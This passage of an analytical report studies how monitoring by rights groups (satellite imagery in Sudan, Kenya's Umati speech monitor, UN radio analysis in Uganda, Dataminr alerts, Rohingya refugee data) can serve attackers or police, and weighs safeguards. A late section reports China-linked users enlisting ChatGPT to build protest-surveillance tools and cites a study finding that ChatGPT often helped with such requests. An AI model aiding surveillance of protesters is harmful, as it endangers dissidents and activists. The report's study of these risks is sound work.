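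A second case concerns the rebels, who also read the project's reports. On 25 January 2012, the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Siege* warned that the army was preparing to attack the Kauda Valley, a rebel stronghold in South Kordofan's Nuba Mountains. Road crews were within 10 kilometres of finishing the roads that heavy armour would need. Three days later, rebels captured 29 Chinese workers who were building a road in the same state. According to CounterVortex's *Sudan*, the rebels said they had attacked a military convoy and also captured nine soldiers. GPS Daily's *Chinese workers in good shape* reported the Chinese embassy's account that the rebels had attacked the workers' camp. The rebels released the workers unharmed after 11 days.

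The evidence establishes only the order of events. Showing that the report contributed would require evidence that the rebels had read it and that the captives worked on one of the roads in its images. The rebels also had other ways to learn about the roads, since they were fighting in the area and the state's governor had announced in October 2011 that road projects would be "the weapon for defeating the enemies".

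The same problem arises with the Satellite Sentinel Project's *Chokepoint*, published two days after the warning about Kauda. The report described an army base at Toroge, on a road that refugees used to reach South Sudan. It counted 80 to 90 tents and listed artillery, infantry fighting vehicles and what looked like battle tanks. A month later the rebels reportedly retook Toroge. The two sides were already fighting there, and the Enough Project, Prendergast's campaign group, had eyewitness accounts of bombardment by both sides that matched the report's images. The rebels plainly knew where the base was, but the count of tents and vehicles inside might still have helped them.

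### Eyes on Darfur

Amnesty International had earlier tried to use satellite images to deter attacks. In June 2007 it launched Eyes on Darfur, a website that showed regularly updated images of 12 villages. WBFO's *Sudan's At-Risk Villages Get Help from Satellites* (2007) reported that Amnesty chose villages that nobody had yet attacked but seemed likely targets, partly because they were close to resources such as water. An Amnesty analyst quoted in Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* said the real purpose was "a deterrent effect".

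Between January 2008 and March 2009, government forces and allied militias attacked four of the 12 villages, according to Amnesty International USA's *Darfur* (2009). In December 2010, attackers burned the villages of Negeha and Jaghara, in an area the project had listed as at risk. Amnesty International USA (2017) counted 819 damaged structures there. For *Technology for Human Rights*, Amnesty's internal evaluation of its satellite work, Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno (2011) interviewed 31 people involved in that work. Most felt that images could not act as a deterrent. They thought the images had helped elsewhere, for example in a campaign against forced evictions in Chad, but always alongside lobbying and publicity.

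Attackers hit four of the 12 villages Amnesty was watching. To tell whether monitoring failed, or even led attackers to pick those villages, we would need to know what happened to similar villages that nobody watched. If attackers hit 20% of those, the 33% rate in the watched villages would look like harm from monitoring, but chance alone would produce four or more attacks in 12 villages about one time in five. If they hit 50% of the unwatched villages, monitoring would seem to have protected people, but chance would produce four or fewer attacks about as often. The real uncertainty would be larger, because one offensive may hit several neighbouring villages at once.

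*Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, a dissertation project by the political scientist Grant Gordon that began in 2015, examined monitoring at three levels: worldwide trends, the effect of the Darfur satellite project on violence, and decisions by individual members of the Congolese army. The project description gives no comparison group or estimate for Darfur, so it doesn't establish whether violence there rose or fell.

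Any such study has to account for how Amnesty chose the villages. All 12 were intact at the start, so a comparison of violence before and after the launch would show an increase even if monitoring did nothing. The comparison villages would also have to be intact in mid-2007 and under similar threat. If the comparison villages were safer to begin with, monitoring would look harmful. The attackers might also have moved on to villages that weren't on the website, which would make the monitored ones look safer without reducing the number of attacks. A study could check for this by measuring whether violence rose in nearby villages after the launch.

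### El Fasher and the Yale lab

Raymond's lab at Yale had much better satellites when it watched El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that Sudan's army held. The paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) had besieged it since May 2024. In August 2025, the BBC's *Barrier being built around besieged Sudan city, satellite images show* described the lab's images of an earth wall that the RSF was building around the city. By 26 September the wall was 68 kilometres long, with a gap of only three or four kilometres, according to Sudan Tribune (2025). The lab warned that the RSF was creating "a literal kill box".

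The RSF took the city on 26 October and reportedly killed tens of thousands of people. GPS Daily's *In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher* noted that the lab had been alerting the UN and the United States throughout the siege. As at Abyei, the warning was early and specific, but nobody with the power to stop the attack did. The world paid attention only after the killing, when the lab published images of objects the size of human bodies beside RSF vehicles and patches of reddish earth. Columbia Journalism Review's *How Bloodstains Photographed from Space Brought Attention to a Forgotten War* (2026) quotes a Sudan specialist who called the coverage "too little, too late".

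The RSF probably learned nothing from the lab's maps of the wall, since it had built the wall. The pictures of bodies may have given it one more reason to destroy evidence, because they publicized that graves and bloodstains were visible from space. Middle East Eye reported that after the city fell, the lab found signs that the RSF was burning bodies. But killers have always had other reasons to destroy evidence, and here too the order of events is known but not whether the publicity led to the burning.

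In 2026 the lab decided case by case how much to release. Dabanga's *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab* says that in January the lab reported that the army and its allies were building earthworks around El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, but withheld further operational details because of concerns about civilian safety. By the end of June it was publishing much more. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan army fortifies El Obeid as paramilitary forces mass for assault* (2026) reported that the lab had counted 14 army checkpoints and 51 kilometres of walls and trenches. The lab also found more than 700 new shelters in camps for displaced people. One plausible reason is that the RSF had by then surrounded the city on three sides and could see many of the defences for itself.

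In *Military Assistance to RSF Occurring at ENDF Base in Asosa, Ethiopia*, Andersen, Chausse and colleagues (2026) concluded with high confidence that activity at an Ethiopian army base was consistent with military assistance to the RSF. None of the 14 other Ethiopian bases they examined showed the same pattern of commercial lorries unloading pickup-type vehicles. Their report named the base, counted the vehicles and gave the times of some images to the minute. Sudan's army would have obvious reasons to attack such a base, and an attack could endanger civilians because the base is in a town.

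### Who else can get the images

A monitor's caution achieves less if armed groups can get the same images from a company, as some apparently have. The Economist (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese firm, in 2023 for providing images of Ukraine to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. SOFX's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Satellite Firm of Assisting Houthi Attacks* reports that in April 2025 the State Department accused the firm of directly supporting attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels, who used its images to target ships in the Red Sea. These are one government's accusations against a rival's company, and the public statements don't show what the images added to the attackers' other information.

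Before and during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, another Chinese firm, MizarVision, posted free satellite images that labelled American aircraft by type. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reported that they included images of al-Udeid air base in Qatar, which Iran later attacked. Iran hardly needed help to find a large, decades-old base, but it might have wanted to know which aircraft were there. According to The Economist, when outside researchers point out mistakes in MizarVision's labels, its engineers can use the corrections to improve their models. A human-rights group that publishes carefully labelled images of tents or vehicles could also provide training data for a hostile user.

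The US government can restrict which satellite images American companies release. This power, known as shutter control, applies to firms such as Planet Labs and Maxar (now Vantor) but not, as Asia Times points out, to the Chinese firm MizarVision. The Yale lab used images from both American firms for its Asosa report, so a US order could leave it without its sharpest images while MizarVision kept publishing. The lab would still have images from Sentinel, the European Union's free satellite programme, but they are much less detailed.

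Controls on suppliers also depend on knowing where the images go. A group of China-based scholars and former military officers said that most of MizarVision's original images came from American and European satellites, while Vantor told FlightGlobal that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Both could be right, because a firm can buy images from a reseller, license them or copy them from elsewhere. Even a supplier that vets every direct customer can lose track of its images once a customer resells them. Pekingnology explains that analysts can work out which satellites could have taken an image by comparing its time, viewing angle and resolution with public orbit data, but this doesn't reveal who sold it.

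### Delay

Delaying publication is the simplest safeguard for a monitor to adopt, and publication dates can be used to estimate its drawbacks. The table applies a hypothetical 21-day delay to five warnings from Sudan. The dates come from the Satellite Sentinel Project's records and, for El Fasher, from the news reports above.

| Warning | Published | Attack or fall | Days of notice | Notice after a 21-day delay |
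|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern forces inside Abyei | 22 March 2011 | 21 May 2011 | 60 | 39 |
| Further incursion into Abyei | 25 April 2011 | 21 May 2011 | 26 | 5 |
| Troops massing before the attack on Kadugli | 26 May 2011 | 5 June 2011 | 10 | None |
| Force approaching Kurmuk, Blue Nile | 23 September 2011 | 2 November 2011 | 40 | 19 |
| Wall almost closed around El Fasher | 26 September 2025 | 26 October 2025 | 30 | 9 |

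Raymond's shorter count would leave no warning at Abyei, but going by the publication dates, the March report would still have come more than five weeks ahead. Delay does the most harm when an army moves quickly, as it did before Kadugli, and less harm when the army spends months building roads or walls.

The table includes only warnings that came true, so it omits false alarms. The Kauda alert may have been one. Harvard's account, which runs to June 2012, records no ground assault on the valley. The army may have changed its plans because of the publicity, run out of time before the rains, or never intended to attack that year. Deterrence is hard to measure partly because, when no attack follows a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning worked or was wrong.

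What delay protects depends on what moves. Andersen and colleagues published these counts for the Asosa base:

| Image | Light vehicles | Possible armoured carriers | Tents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 120 | 0 | 5 |
| 24 January 2026 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 28 January | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 18 February | 200 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 March | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 29 March, 04:58 UTC | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| 29 March, 12:21 UTC | 35 | 25 | 15 |

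The report came out on 8 April, ten days after the last image. By then the vehicle counts were nearly useless to a bomber pilot, because vehicles moved so quickly: 200 had earlier disappeared within 19 days, and 15 possible armoured carriers had left in under eight hours. But the fuel tanks had been there for years, so their locations were still useful. Delaying publication would similarly protect a column of families on a road much better than people in a village or a long-standing camp. It may also protect an armed group's vehicles better than the civilians the group threatens.

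### Coarser images

The Asosa report also shows how much information is lost at lower image resolution. For 9 to 11 November 2025 the lab had only low-resolution images, from which it could report some activity and possible ground clearing but no counts. Its sharpest images showed dark tubes 1.6 metres long, consistent with the barrels of heavy machine guns, lying beside vehicles with new gun mounts. Much of the case against Ethiopia depends on this kind of detail, including the size and colour of vehicles that didn't match the Ethiopian army's. By 29 March someone had put white coverings where the tubes had been, possibly to hide them from above.

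Restricting a monitor to coarse images would limit its ability to prove atrocities more than its ability to warn of them. A 68-kilometre wall would be visible in images far too coarse to show a body, so such a monitor could still have warned about the siege of El Fasher, but it could not have produced the pictures of the dead that finally got the world's attention. Coarse images can also reveal information useful to an attacker. The Landsat method can detect a burned village without showing individual huts, and journalists spotted Russian army camps in coarse radar images.

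Blurring a published satellite image protects only against people who can't get a sharper one. If the report gives the place and date, a hostile reader with money can try to buy a sharp image of the same spot, perhaps through a reseller.

### Withheld coordinates

Leaving out coordinates does not hide a location if other details in the report reveal it. A picture of a river bend beside a named town, or a description of an exit road, is often enough to find the place on a public map. At El Nahud, the lab therefore withheld the pictures of damage as well as the exact locations.

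That directly harms people trying to leave, who need to know which road has a new checkpoint and where the troops are coming from. According to the Brookings article, people could flee straight into an attack if analysts misjudge its direction. A vague warning avoids giving them bad directions but leaves them to guess which way to go.

Precise locations are safer to publish after an attack is over, but not always safe. In May 2026, fire damaged Kauda's town centre and at least five surrounding settlements and farmland areas. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Fire damage to civilian areas in Kauda, South Kordofan, Sudan* gives the distance of some of the burned areas from Kauda's airport, which helps investigators check its findings. It also quotes a resident who said that sick and disabled people had been left behind in their houses. If armed men return, a damage map may show them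 where people who couldn't flee are living.

One compromise is to give exact locations privately to aid agencies and governments and tell the public only the district. This would keep the details from most hostile readers, provided no recipient leaks them. But private warnings seem easy to ignore, since the lab's alerts to the UN and the United States about El Fasher didn't bring a rescue. They also may not reach residents. During the siege, residents relied on scarce satellite internet connections, and some recorded voice messages and carried them to an access point to send. Any warning broadcast widely enough to reach them would probably have reached the RSF too.

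## Case reports on the monitoring of speech and open sources

Social media posts usually come with a name, whereas a satellite image of a village doesn't show who lives there. People who monitor speech therefore start much closer to the information that police want, and they have to decide what to do with the names. Kenya's Umati project is one of the easier cases to examine because its staff published their forms, scoring rules and code.

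### Umati and the Kenyan state

After Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007, ethnic violence killed more than 1,000 people and drove over half a million from their homes. Many Kenyans blamed inflammatory speeches, radio talk and text messages. Before the next election, in March 2013, the research arm of iHub, a Nairobi technology centre, and the software group Ushahidi set up Umati (Swahili for "crowd"). Its monitors spent eight hours a day reading blogs, Facebook pages, tweets and newspaper comments in English, Swahili, the slang Sheng and five other languages. They looked for "dangerous speech", meaning speech that could help bring about violence by one group against another. Susan Benesch, who coined the term, advised them. Benesch (2014) reports in *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* that they collected 5,683 hateful statements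 in eight months. A quarter contained a call to beat, kill or evict people because of their group.

iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) sets out the method. A monitor pasted each statement into a form that asked for the speaker's name or online handle, what kind of person the speaker was, who was likely to act on the words, and where any harm was supposed to happen. The monitor then scored the content and the speaker's influence from 1 to 3, and the two scores determined the category:

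| Content | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely inflammatory | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| Moderately inflammatory | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| Extremely inflammatory | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

Umati's monitors classed any call to kill, beat or forcefully evict as extremely inflammatory. Below that level, the category could depend on the speaker. A moderately inflammatory remark stayed in the middle category if an obscure commenter made it, but moved to the top one if a popular politician did. The monitors therefore had to learn something about speakers to judge the danger, but they did not need to publish what they learned.

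The project's staff didn't want to help prosecute anyone. iHub's *Umati* (2013) describes the project as "not a legal or policing body" and says it aimed to reduce violence by mobilising civil society. But in the same document, the team asked the public for examples of dangerous speech to help it report to "the relevant authorities". The team also forwarded calls for help and the most dangerous statements to Uchaguzi, an election-reporting platform whose partners included law enforcement agencies.

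*Monitoring Online Dangerous Speech in Kenya* (2014), which two of Umati's leaders wrote for EISF, a network of aid-agency security staff, describes how monitors handled imminent threats. They emailed the relevant details to a list of donors, partners and Uchaguzi decision-makers. They did this five times between January and April 2013, and teams on the ground responded. The emails are hard to fault, because an early-warning project that never passed on a threat would be of little use. But they mean that Umati's distance from the police depended on what its staff chose to send, and to whom.

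Kenya already had a body for policing hate speech, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), set up in 2008. Kaberia and Musau (2013), in *Kenyan Authorities in the Dock Over Hate Speech*, reported that the NCIC was investigating six people over online posts, including the blogger Dennis Itumbi, who denied the allegations. The maximum penalty was three years in prison and a fine of a million shillings. Neither their article nor the staff's own accounts describe an arrest based on Umati's records. The commission was also not very effective at the time. Benesch found that it had referred many cases to prosecutors by early 2014, but no court had fully tried one, and the commission had resorted to sending private warning letters to public officials.

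Umati's statistics did enter the debate about policing, in a distorted form. Kenya's chief prosecutor had complained that most people who wrote hate messages were anonymous. Kaberia and Musau countered that the state could trace more of them, citing Umati's finding that 90% of people using dangerous speech "did not bother to hide their real identities". But Umati counted commenters as identifiable if they used any name, because its staff had trouble telling real names from fake ones. Its figure therefore shows only that most posts came from named accounts, which the police can follow without knowing who owns them. The EISF article says that speakers could be identified through their real names, the email addresses behind their pseudonyms or their online history, but that Umati's staff didn't try to identify them.

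From July 2013 the team tried to automate the work. By 2015 its program Trawler was continually collecting posts from a list of accounts, pages and groups on Facebook, Twitter and the comment service Disqus. The filter meant to pick out discriminatory posts was unfinished, and people still had to judge most of what it let through. iHub put the code on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and kept the data private but let outside researchers use it under an "honour code". The collection code was the most complete part of the public code, but it had the least to do with hate speech and would work just as well on a list of opposition accounts.

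Kenyan officials might have wanted such a program, since they had told Kaberia and Musau that the government lacked the software to trace online offenders. There is no sign that they took Umati's program. Years later, an NCIC commissioner told members of parliament that the commission was developing its own open-source software to monitor online hate speech, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

The state's use of its own monitoring looks quite different from Umati's. In 2022 the NCIC's chairman said it was closely watching 36 bloggers from the two main political camps (Capital FM, 2022). Nine were already in court, and the commission planned to take the other 27 there, publish their names and seek suspension of their accounts. In June 2026 the commission said it would periodically publish lists of political leaders who engage in hate speech, as Otieno (2026) reports in *NCIC puts on notice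 political leaders spreading hate speech and division*.

*Kenya*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, objects to similar plans by the police to monitor politicians' posts. It argues that the technology lets officials build profiles of many users who aren't politicians, and that the NCIC's definition of hate speech is too broad. It is less clear whether the commission mainly pursues critics. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, lists people under investigation who include Rigathi Gachagua, a former deputy president, but also two serving cabinet secretaries. None of this involved repurposing Umati, though the commission was using its legal mandate and its own staff to do the kind of work that Umati's founders had ruled out for themselves.

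### The warning about Myanmar

In 2014, Umati's staff helped civil society groups in Nigeria adopt their method, researchers adapted it for a pilot study in Ethiopia, and the team travelled to Myanmar to advise local organisations. In *Fighting hate speech in Myanmar*, Chouchane (2015) doubted that the method would work there. Chouchane argued that fighting hate speech requires active commitment from the government, as in Kenya, whereas Myanmar's government used hate speech to marginalise the country's Muslim minority and supported radical figures such as the monk Ashin Wirathu. Few people in Myanmar were online, and a program that searches Facebook would miss the DVDs and street sermons through which extremists spread much of their message.

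Chouchane worried that the project would be ineffective, but the same facts suggest that it could also have been dangerous. Suppose a monitor in Myanmar found an angry post by a Rohingya Muslim calling for revenge after an attack. Under Umati's rules, the post would correctly go in the top category. In Kenya, such posts were then sent to people who might prevent violence, some of them in law enforcement. In Myanmar, doing the same could have identified the author to a government that was siding with the attackers. The country's president had recently promised action against anyone who threatened the stability of the state, and a file of such posts would have given the government a list of people to act against. A group could use Umati's form and scoring table unchanged in Myanmar, but it would need entirely different rules about who receives the results.

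Chouchane was warning of a risk rather than reporting harm, since no such project had yet run in Myanmar for long. The warning suggests that a group adopting a speech-monitoring method should first examine the list of recipients. Umati sent emails five times, and although this was a small part of its work in Kenya, it would have been the most dangerous part of a similar project in Myanmar.

### Radio monitoring and incitement rules in Uganda

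In Uganda's 2014 census, 55% of households named radio as their main source of information, while 7% named the internet. A UN data laboratory in Kampala therefore worked with Stellenbosch University in South Africa to build a tool that searched talk shows and phone-ins to inform development and relief work. Pilot studies looked at attitudes to refugees, small disasters, health services, malaria and public-information campaigns. Only the refugee study, which was meant to help prevent conflict with local people, comes close to rights monitoring.

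*Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2017) describes a system for monitoring radio stations in Kampala and the northern city of Gulu. Small computers with FM antennas recorded the broadcasts, and software removed the music. Speech recognition then transcribed the speech, getting about 50% of words right in Luganda and 60% in Acholi. For each topic, analysts listed words to require, words that counted as extra evidence and words to exclude. The health filter searched for the Luganda words for "doctor" and "medicine", and it rejected a phrase that literally means "eating life" because people use it to mean enjoying themselves. Analysts listened to the top-ranked clips, discarded the mistakes, translated the rest and noted whether the speaker was, for instance, an official or a member of the public. Of the 80,166 matches they had checked, about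 96% were irrelevant, including more than 18,000 from adverts. They had fully transcribed and categorised 873.

The software identifies topics only by those word lists, so an operator could use it to monitor an opposition party by replacing "doctor" and "medicine" with the names of politicians. This could save a government a good deal of labour. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis estimate that Uganda's 216 stations each broadcast for 18 hours a day and that a quarter of this is talk. Listening to all 972 hours of daily talk would take more than 120 people working eight-hour shifts. A filter that is wrong 96% of the time would still save most of that work, and a security service might worry less than a UN agency about what it missed.

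The Ugandan government was already receiving some of the results. Staff from the health ministry and the national emergency centre contributed to the pilot studies. During the Covid pandemic, UN Global Pulse, the UN's data-innovation programme, gave the health ministry information about rumours people were discussing on local radio, so that it and its partners could correct them. For this intended use, the ministry needed only a summary of which rumours were spreading, but the recordings behind the summary also contained the voices of the people who had repeated them.

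Uganda's broadcasting regulator shows how a state can abuse the category of incitement. In 2019 it ordered 13 radio and television stations to suspend senior news staff after the stations covered the arrest of Bobi Wine, a pop star and opposition politician. It accused the stations of carrying "extremist or anarchic messages, including incitement of violence", according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Legalbrief's *Uganda court blocks bid to suspend journalists* reports that the High Court stopped the suspensions, and that the judge ruled that national security was no excuse for violating people's rights. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that in October the regulator accused the 13 stations of breaking broadcasting standards, told five of them to explain why they should keep their licences, and suspended a radio show. According to the International Press Institute, before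 the 2026 elections the regulator suspended three presenters after critical coverage of senior officials and, citing a licensing problem, closed a station just before a live interview with Bobi Wine.

This is a well-documented case of incitement rules being used against critics, but nothing connects it to the UN's tool. A regulator doesn't need speech recognition to notice that 13 stations have covered the arrest of the country's best-known opposition politician. The tool would be much more useful to officials who wanted to find an unknown caller on a small station in Gulu.

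### Dataminr

Dataminr is a New York company that scans social media and sends its customers alerts about breaking events. It originally served hedge funds that wanted to trade on news before anyone else, according to The Intercept (2020), and later sold its services to police forces and the Pentagon. Its clients also include news organisations. A single stream of alerts can include both what rights monitors look for and what police look for, which makes Dataminr a useful case even though it is not an example of a human-rights tool being turned on protesters.

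The overlap between human-rights monitoring and surveillance was plain in 2020, when protests spread across the United States after police killed George Floyd. According to company documents seen by The Intercept (2020), Dataminr told staff to look for "lethal force used against protesters by police or vice-versa", new police shootings that people might see as racially biased, arson and looting. A human-rights group could have given its own researchers half of these instructions. Dataminr forwarded the results to government customers through its First Alert service.

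Some of the alerts had little to do with danger. Gizmodo quotes one sent to Minneapolis police that reads simply "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale". Jason Wilcox, a Dataminr executive, told staff that the service wasn't surveillance but "situational awareness", which let customers respond faster when lives were at stake. He also said its tools had identified police brutality during the protests. He may well have been right on both points. Police do need to hear quickly about a shooting in a crowd, but it is harder to see how an alert about a peaceful protest would help save lives.

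Dataminr's algorithm seems to have been less important than the company's marketing suggested. Insiders told The Intercept that a large group of analysts did much of the work through constant keyword searches, and that the result was often ordinary racial profiling. If so, restricting the company's machine learning would have changed little, since the staff's search terms determined whom they watched.

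Dataminr continued to alert law enforcement to protests after that summer. When the Supreme Court's draft decision ending the constitutional right to abortion leaked in 2022, the company regularly sent the US Marshals Service the times and places of upcoming abortion-rights rallies, according to Privacy International's *Dataminr alerts US Marshals to pro-choice protests*. On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas's attack on Israel, it began alerting Los Angeles police to protests about the war, according to The Intercept (2025). The first alert cited a tweet about a "Protest mentioning Israel" that was blocking traffic in Beverly Hills. Twitter and Dataminr both denied that monitoring the platform for police in this way is surveillance.

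The alerts don't show what police did with the information, and officers have ordinary reasons to want to know about a blocked road. But an alert about a future rally can be more useful to police than one about a crime in progress, because they can position cameras and officers before anyone arrives. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that the monitoring was especially worrying because the Trump administration was by then targeting Gaza protesters for arrest and deportation.

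### Lists of people and lists of cameras

The deportation campaign used names that other people had collected. *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, a 2026 report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes Catch and Revoke, a programme the US State Department announced in March 2025. Algorithms would gather data from social media profiles, news outlets and "doxing sites", which publish people's identities and personal details without their consent. Officials would then revoke students' visas for pro-Palestinian activism.

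Whether this was repurposing depends on what the people who compiled the names wanted. There are good reasons to document antisemitism on campuses, since a record of incidents helps Jewish students who face threats get universities to take them seriously. If a site's compilers wanted only that, the government repurposed their work, but if they hoped that the people they named would lose their visas, it used the list as they intended. A student on the list is in the same position either way, so a custodian's good intentions offer very little protection once the names are public.

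Such lists also record a judgement about someone's views as a fact that software can look up. Jalal Abukhater, of the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, told CIVICUS that a system asked whether he is anti-Israel would "very obviously" answer yes, because he writes publicly about life in Jerusalem. He pointed out that this isn't a crime. An entry might be a fair summary for a reader who can follow the link and disagree, but an algorithm that gathers names for visa officers may keep only the label.

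A tool built to monitor officials instead of activists can still be repurposed if it relies on face recognition, which works on both. CIVICUS reports that Iran has used face recognition to find protesters and women who break its headscarf rules, and that Russia uses it to stop people who have protested before from joining new protests. If a volunteer group built a better matching program to identify abusive officers, these governments could use it too.

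O Panóptico, a civil society project in Brazil, monitors the authorities without this problem. It records where they have installed face recognition. By April 2026 it had documented 535 projects, which together may cover more than 97 million people. Brazil's data protection law exempts public safety. Yamin Curzi, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, told CIVICUS that city governments sign contracts for these systems without consulting the public.

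The project is about as close to a one-directional system as any in these cases. The authorities already know where they put their cameras, so the list adds almost nothing to their ability to watch people, while residents learn camera locations they were never told. In the earlier formula, C₁ equals C₀ for the state. Someone planning a robbery might learn which streets to avoid, but that is a different and smaller harm. The project is one-directional because it collects contracts and equipment locations. If it had collected the faces of the police officers who operate the cameras, it would still have been aimed at officials, but it would have needed the same software as the system it was criticising.

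### When the state can build its own

These cases matter less if a government can easily make what it wants without help. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that the users had written sales pitches for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and searched them for discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human-rights demonstrations. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including the United States, Germany and Britain.

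Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code that seemed to run the tool. The model most often referenced in the code for analysing the posts was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model made by Meta. Llama has open weights, so the developers could run it on their own machines. Because ChatGPT is a hosted service, OpenAI could see the debugging and end it by closing the accounts. OpenAI could not see whether anyone deployed the tool, and neither it nor Meta could take back a downloaded copy of Llama. The ban took away the developers' coding assistant but probably did little else to hinder them.

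OpenAI later suspended more China-linked accounts, whose users were allegedly working for a government client. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that the users had drafted plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would search social media for extremist, ethnic, religious or political content. Here too, the monitoring itself did not run on OpenAI's models. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested ChatGPT with surveillance requests and found that it still often helped with this kind of work.

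Sales pitches are often exaggerated, and OpenAI could not verify the claims in these ones. The developers' use of ChatGPT to fix bugs also does not show that they needed it, since competent programmers with a government client would probably have managed without it. If so, this strengthens the main point that a state wanting to search social media for protests has several ways to get the software and no particular need for a rights group's version.

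Umati's Trawler did much the same job as the first stage of the Chinese tool, so iHub's decision to publish it added very little for a state with programmers. Withholding it would mostly have inconvenienced the groups in Nigeria and elsewhere that wanted to copy the project. This argument for publishing is weaker for specialised work. The UN laboratory and its university partners built their own speech recognition for Luganda and Acholi, and a Ugandan agency probably could not have downloaded an equivalent at the time. The argument doesn't apply at all to a list of names that took years to compile, or to records that a monitor has gathered from people who trusted it. ChatGPT can write a program to search public posts, but it can't supply the police with private records such as who phoned a human-rights group.

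### Trends, events and names

Monitors often try to reduce the danger by publishing trends without identifying the speakers. Umati reported that calls to kill rose sharply in March 2013, and the UN told Uganda's health ministry which rumours were going round. In these cases, no arrest traces back to a trend report. The outputs that named people led to punishment or were meant to. Nine of the NCIC's 36 bloggers were in court when it announced their number, and Catch and Revoke existed to cancel visas.

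These cases are only weak evidence for releasing trends instead of names, because the difference in outcomes may come from the operators and not from the format. The NCIC and the State Department collected names because they intended to act against the people on their lists. Umati and the UN laboratory had no such intention, so they summarised trends. A fairer comparison would need the same organisation to release both kinds of output to similar recipients, and no case here offers that. Umati comes closest, since it held the names and published the trends, but its names apparently never reached the police.

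Dataminr's alert "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale" names nobody and would pass a rule against personal data, yet police can use it to find everyone at the protest. An alert about an event can be as harmful as a list of names if the recipient can reach the place in time. Delaying alerts would help far more than removing names, because police who received one the next morning would find nobody there. The delay would also make the alert useless to a medic or observer who wanted to get to the protest.

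Trend reports can also do harm without identifying anyone. The misread figure of 90% made tracing speakers look easier than it was. A finding that most calls to violence came from forums in one language could give a government a reason to shut those forums down, even if most of their users had incited nobody. But Umati's staff used their findings to argue for education and for refuting rumours. They also advised the government on its communications policy and took part in a consultation on the hate-speech law, as Okune, Mak'Anyengo and colleagues (2018) recount in *Umati*. If monitors published no figures, those debates would be left to the police.

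Supposedly anonymous trends may also identify people. Umati's 2013 report quoted posts word for word, spelling mistakes included. It replaced the names of tribes with "[tribe]" to avoid spreading hatred, but someone might still find the account by searching for the rest of a public post. Detailed tables carry a similar risk. Suppose Umati had broken its 5,683 statements down by 35 weeks, eight languages, three danger categories and the eight types of speaker on its form. The table would have 35 × 8 × 3 × 8 = 6,720 cells, with fewer than one statement per cell on average. An entry for one religious leader posting in Kalenjin in a particular week might describe a person whom many readers could name.

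Even a coarse trend report usually depends on a detailed database, which police could demand or steal. Umati's monitors recorded each speaker's handle and used the records to study repeat offenders over short periods. After that, they mostly needed the scores. They could have deleted the handles every few weeks and still published nearly all their findings, but they could no longer have checked a disputed classification against the original post, or noticed that someone who had gone quiet in January was calling for killings again in March.

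## Case reports on institutions that hold evidence and personal data

Umati's staff could have deleted the handles they collected, but many custodians have to keep names. A refugee agency needs names to hand out food, and a war-crimes investigator needs names to find witnesses again before a trial. The people in the records then depend on the custodian and on whoever can pressure, fund or replace it.

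The two best-known failures involved systems that registered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and citizens and officials in Afghanistan. Neither system was an AI monitor or was built to document abuses, but rights groups hold many of the same details, including faces, home villages and relatives' names, and often work with the same governments and UN agencies.

### Rohingya refugees' data

Since 2016 more than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, have fled Myanmar for Bangladesh or been expelled. In 2018 the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and Bangladesh's government registered them jointly, collecting family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Bangladesh then issued everyone over 12 a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food and medical care. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) found that by early 2021 Bangladesh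 had passed at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back in. Myanmar approved about 42,000. UNHCR said it did not help draw up the lists, but that the data in lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration.

Of the 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, 23 said that staff had told them to register for the card and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. The other was asked about sharing, but felt he couldn't refuse because he needed the card. One man later saw on his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

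UNHCR's *News comment* (2021), published the same day, gives a very different account. It says staff asked about Myanmar separately, explained in the refugees' own languages that refusing would not affect their aid, and confirmed each family's consent at least twice before anyone signed.

The interviews can't show how common the misunderstanding was, because Myanmar had approved the return of 21 of the 24 refugees interviewed, compared with about 5% of everyone on the lists. UNHCR could have helped settle this by publishing how many people refused, but it told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed. Some refugees had protested in November 2018 partly because they feared this use of their data, so if almost nobody in those camps refused, they probably didn't have much of a choice.

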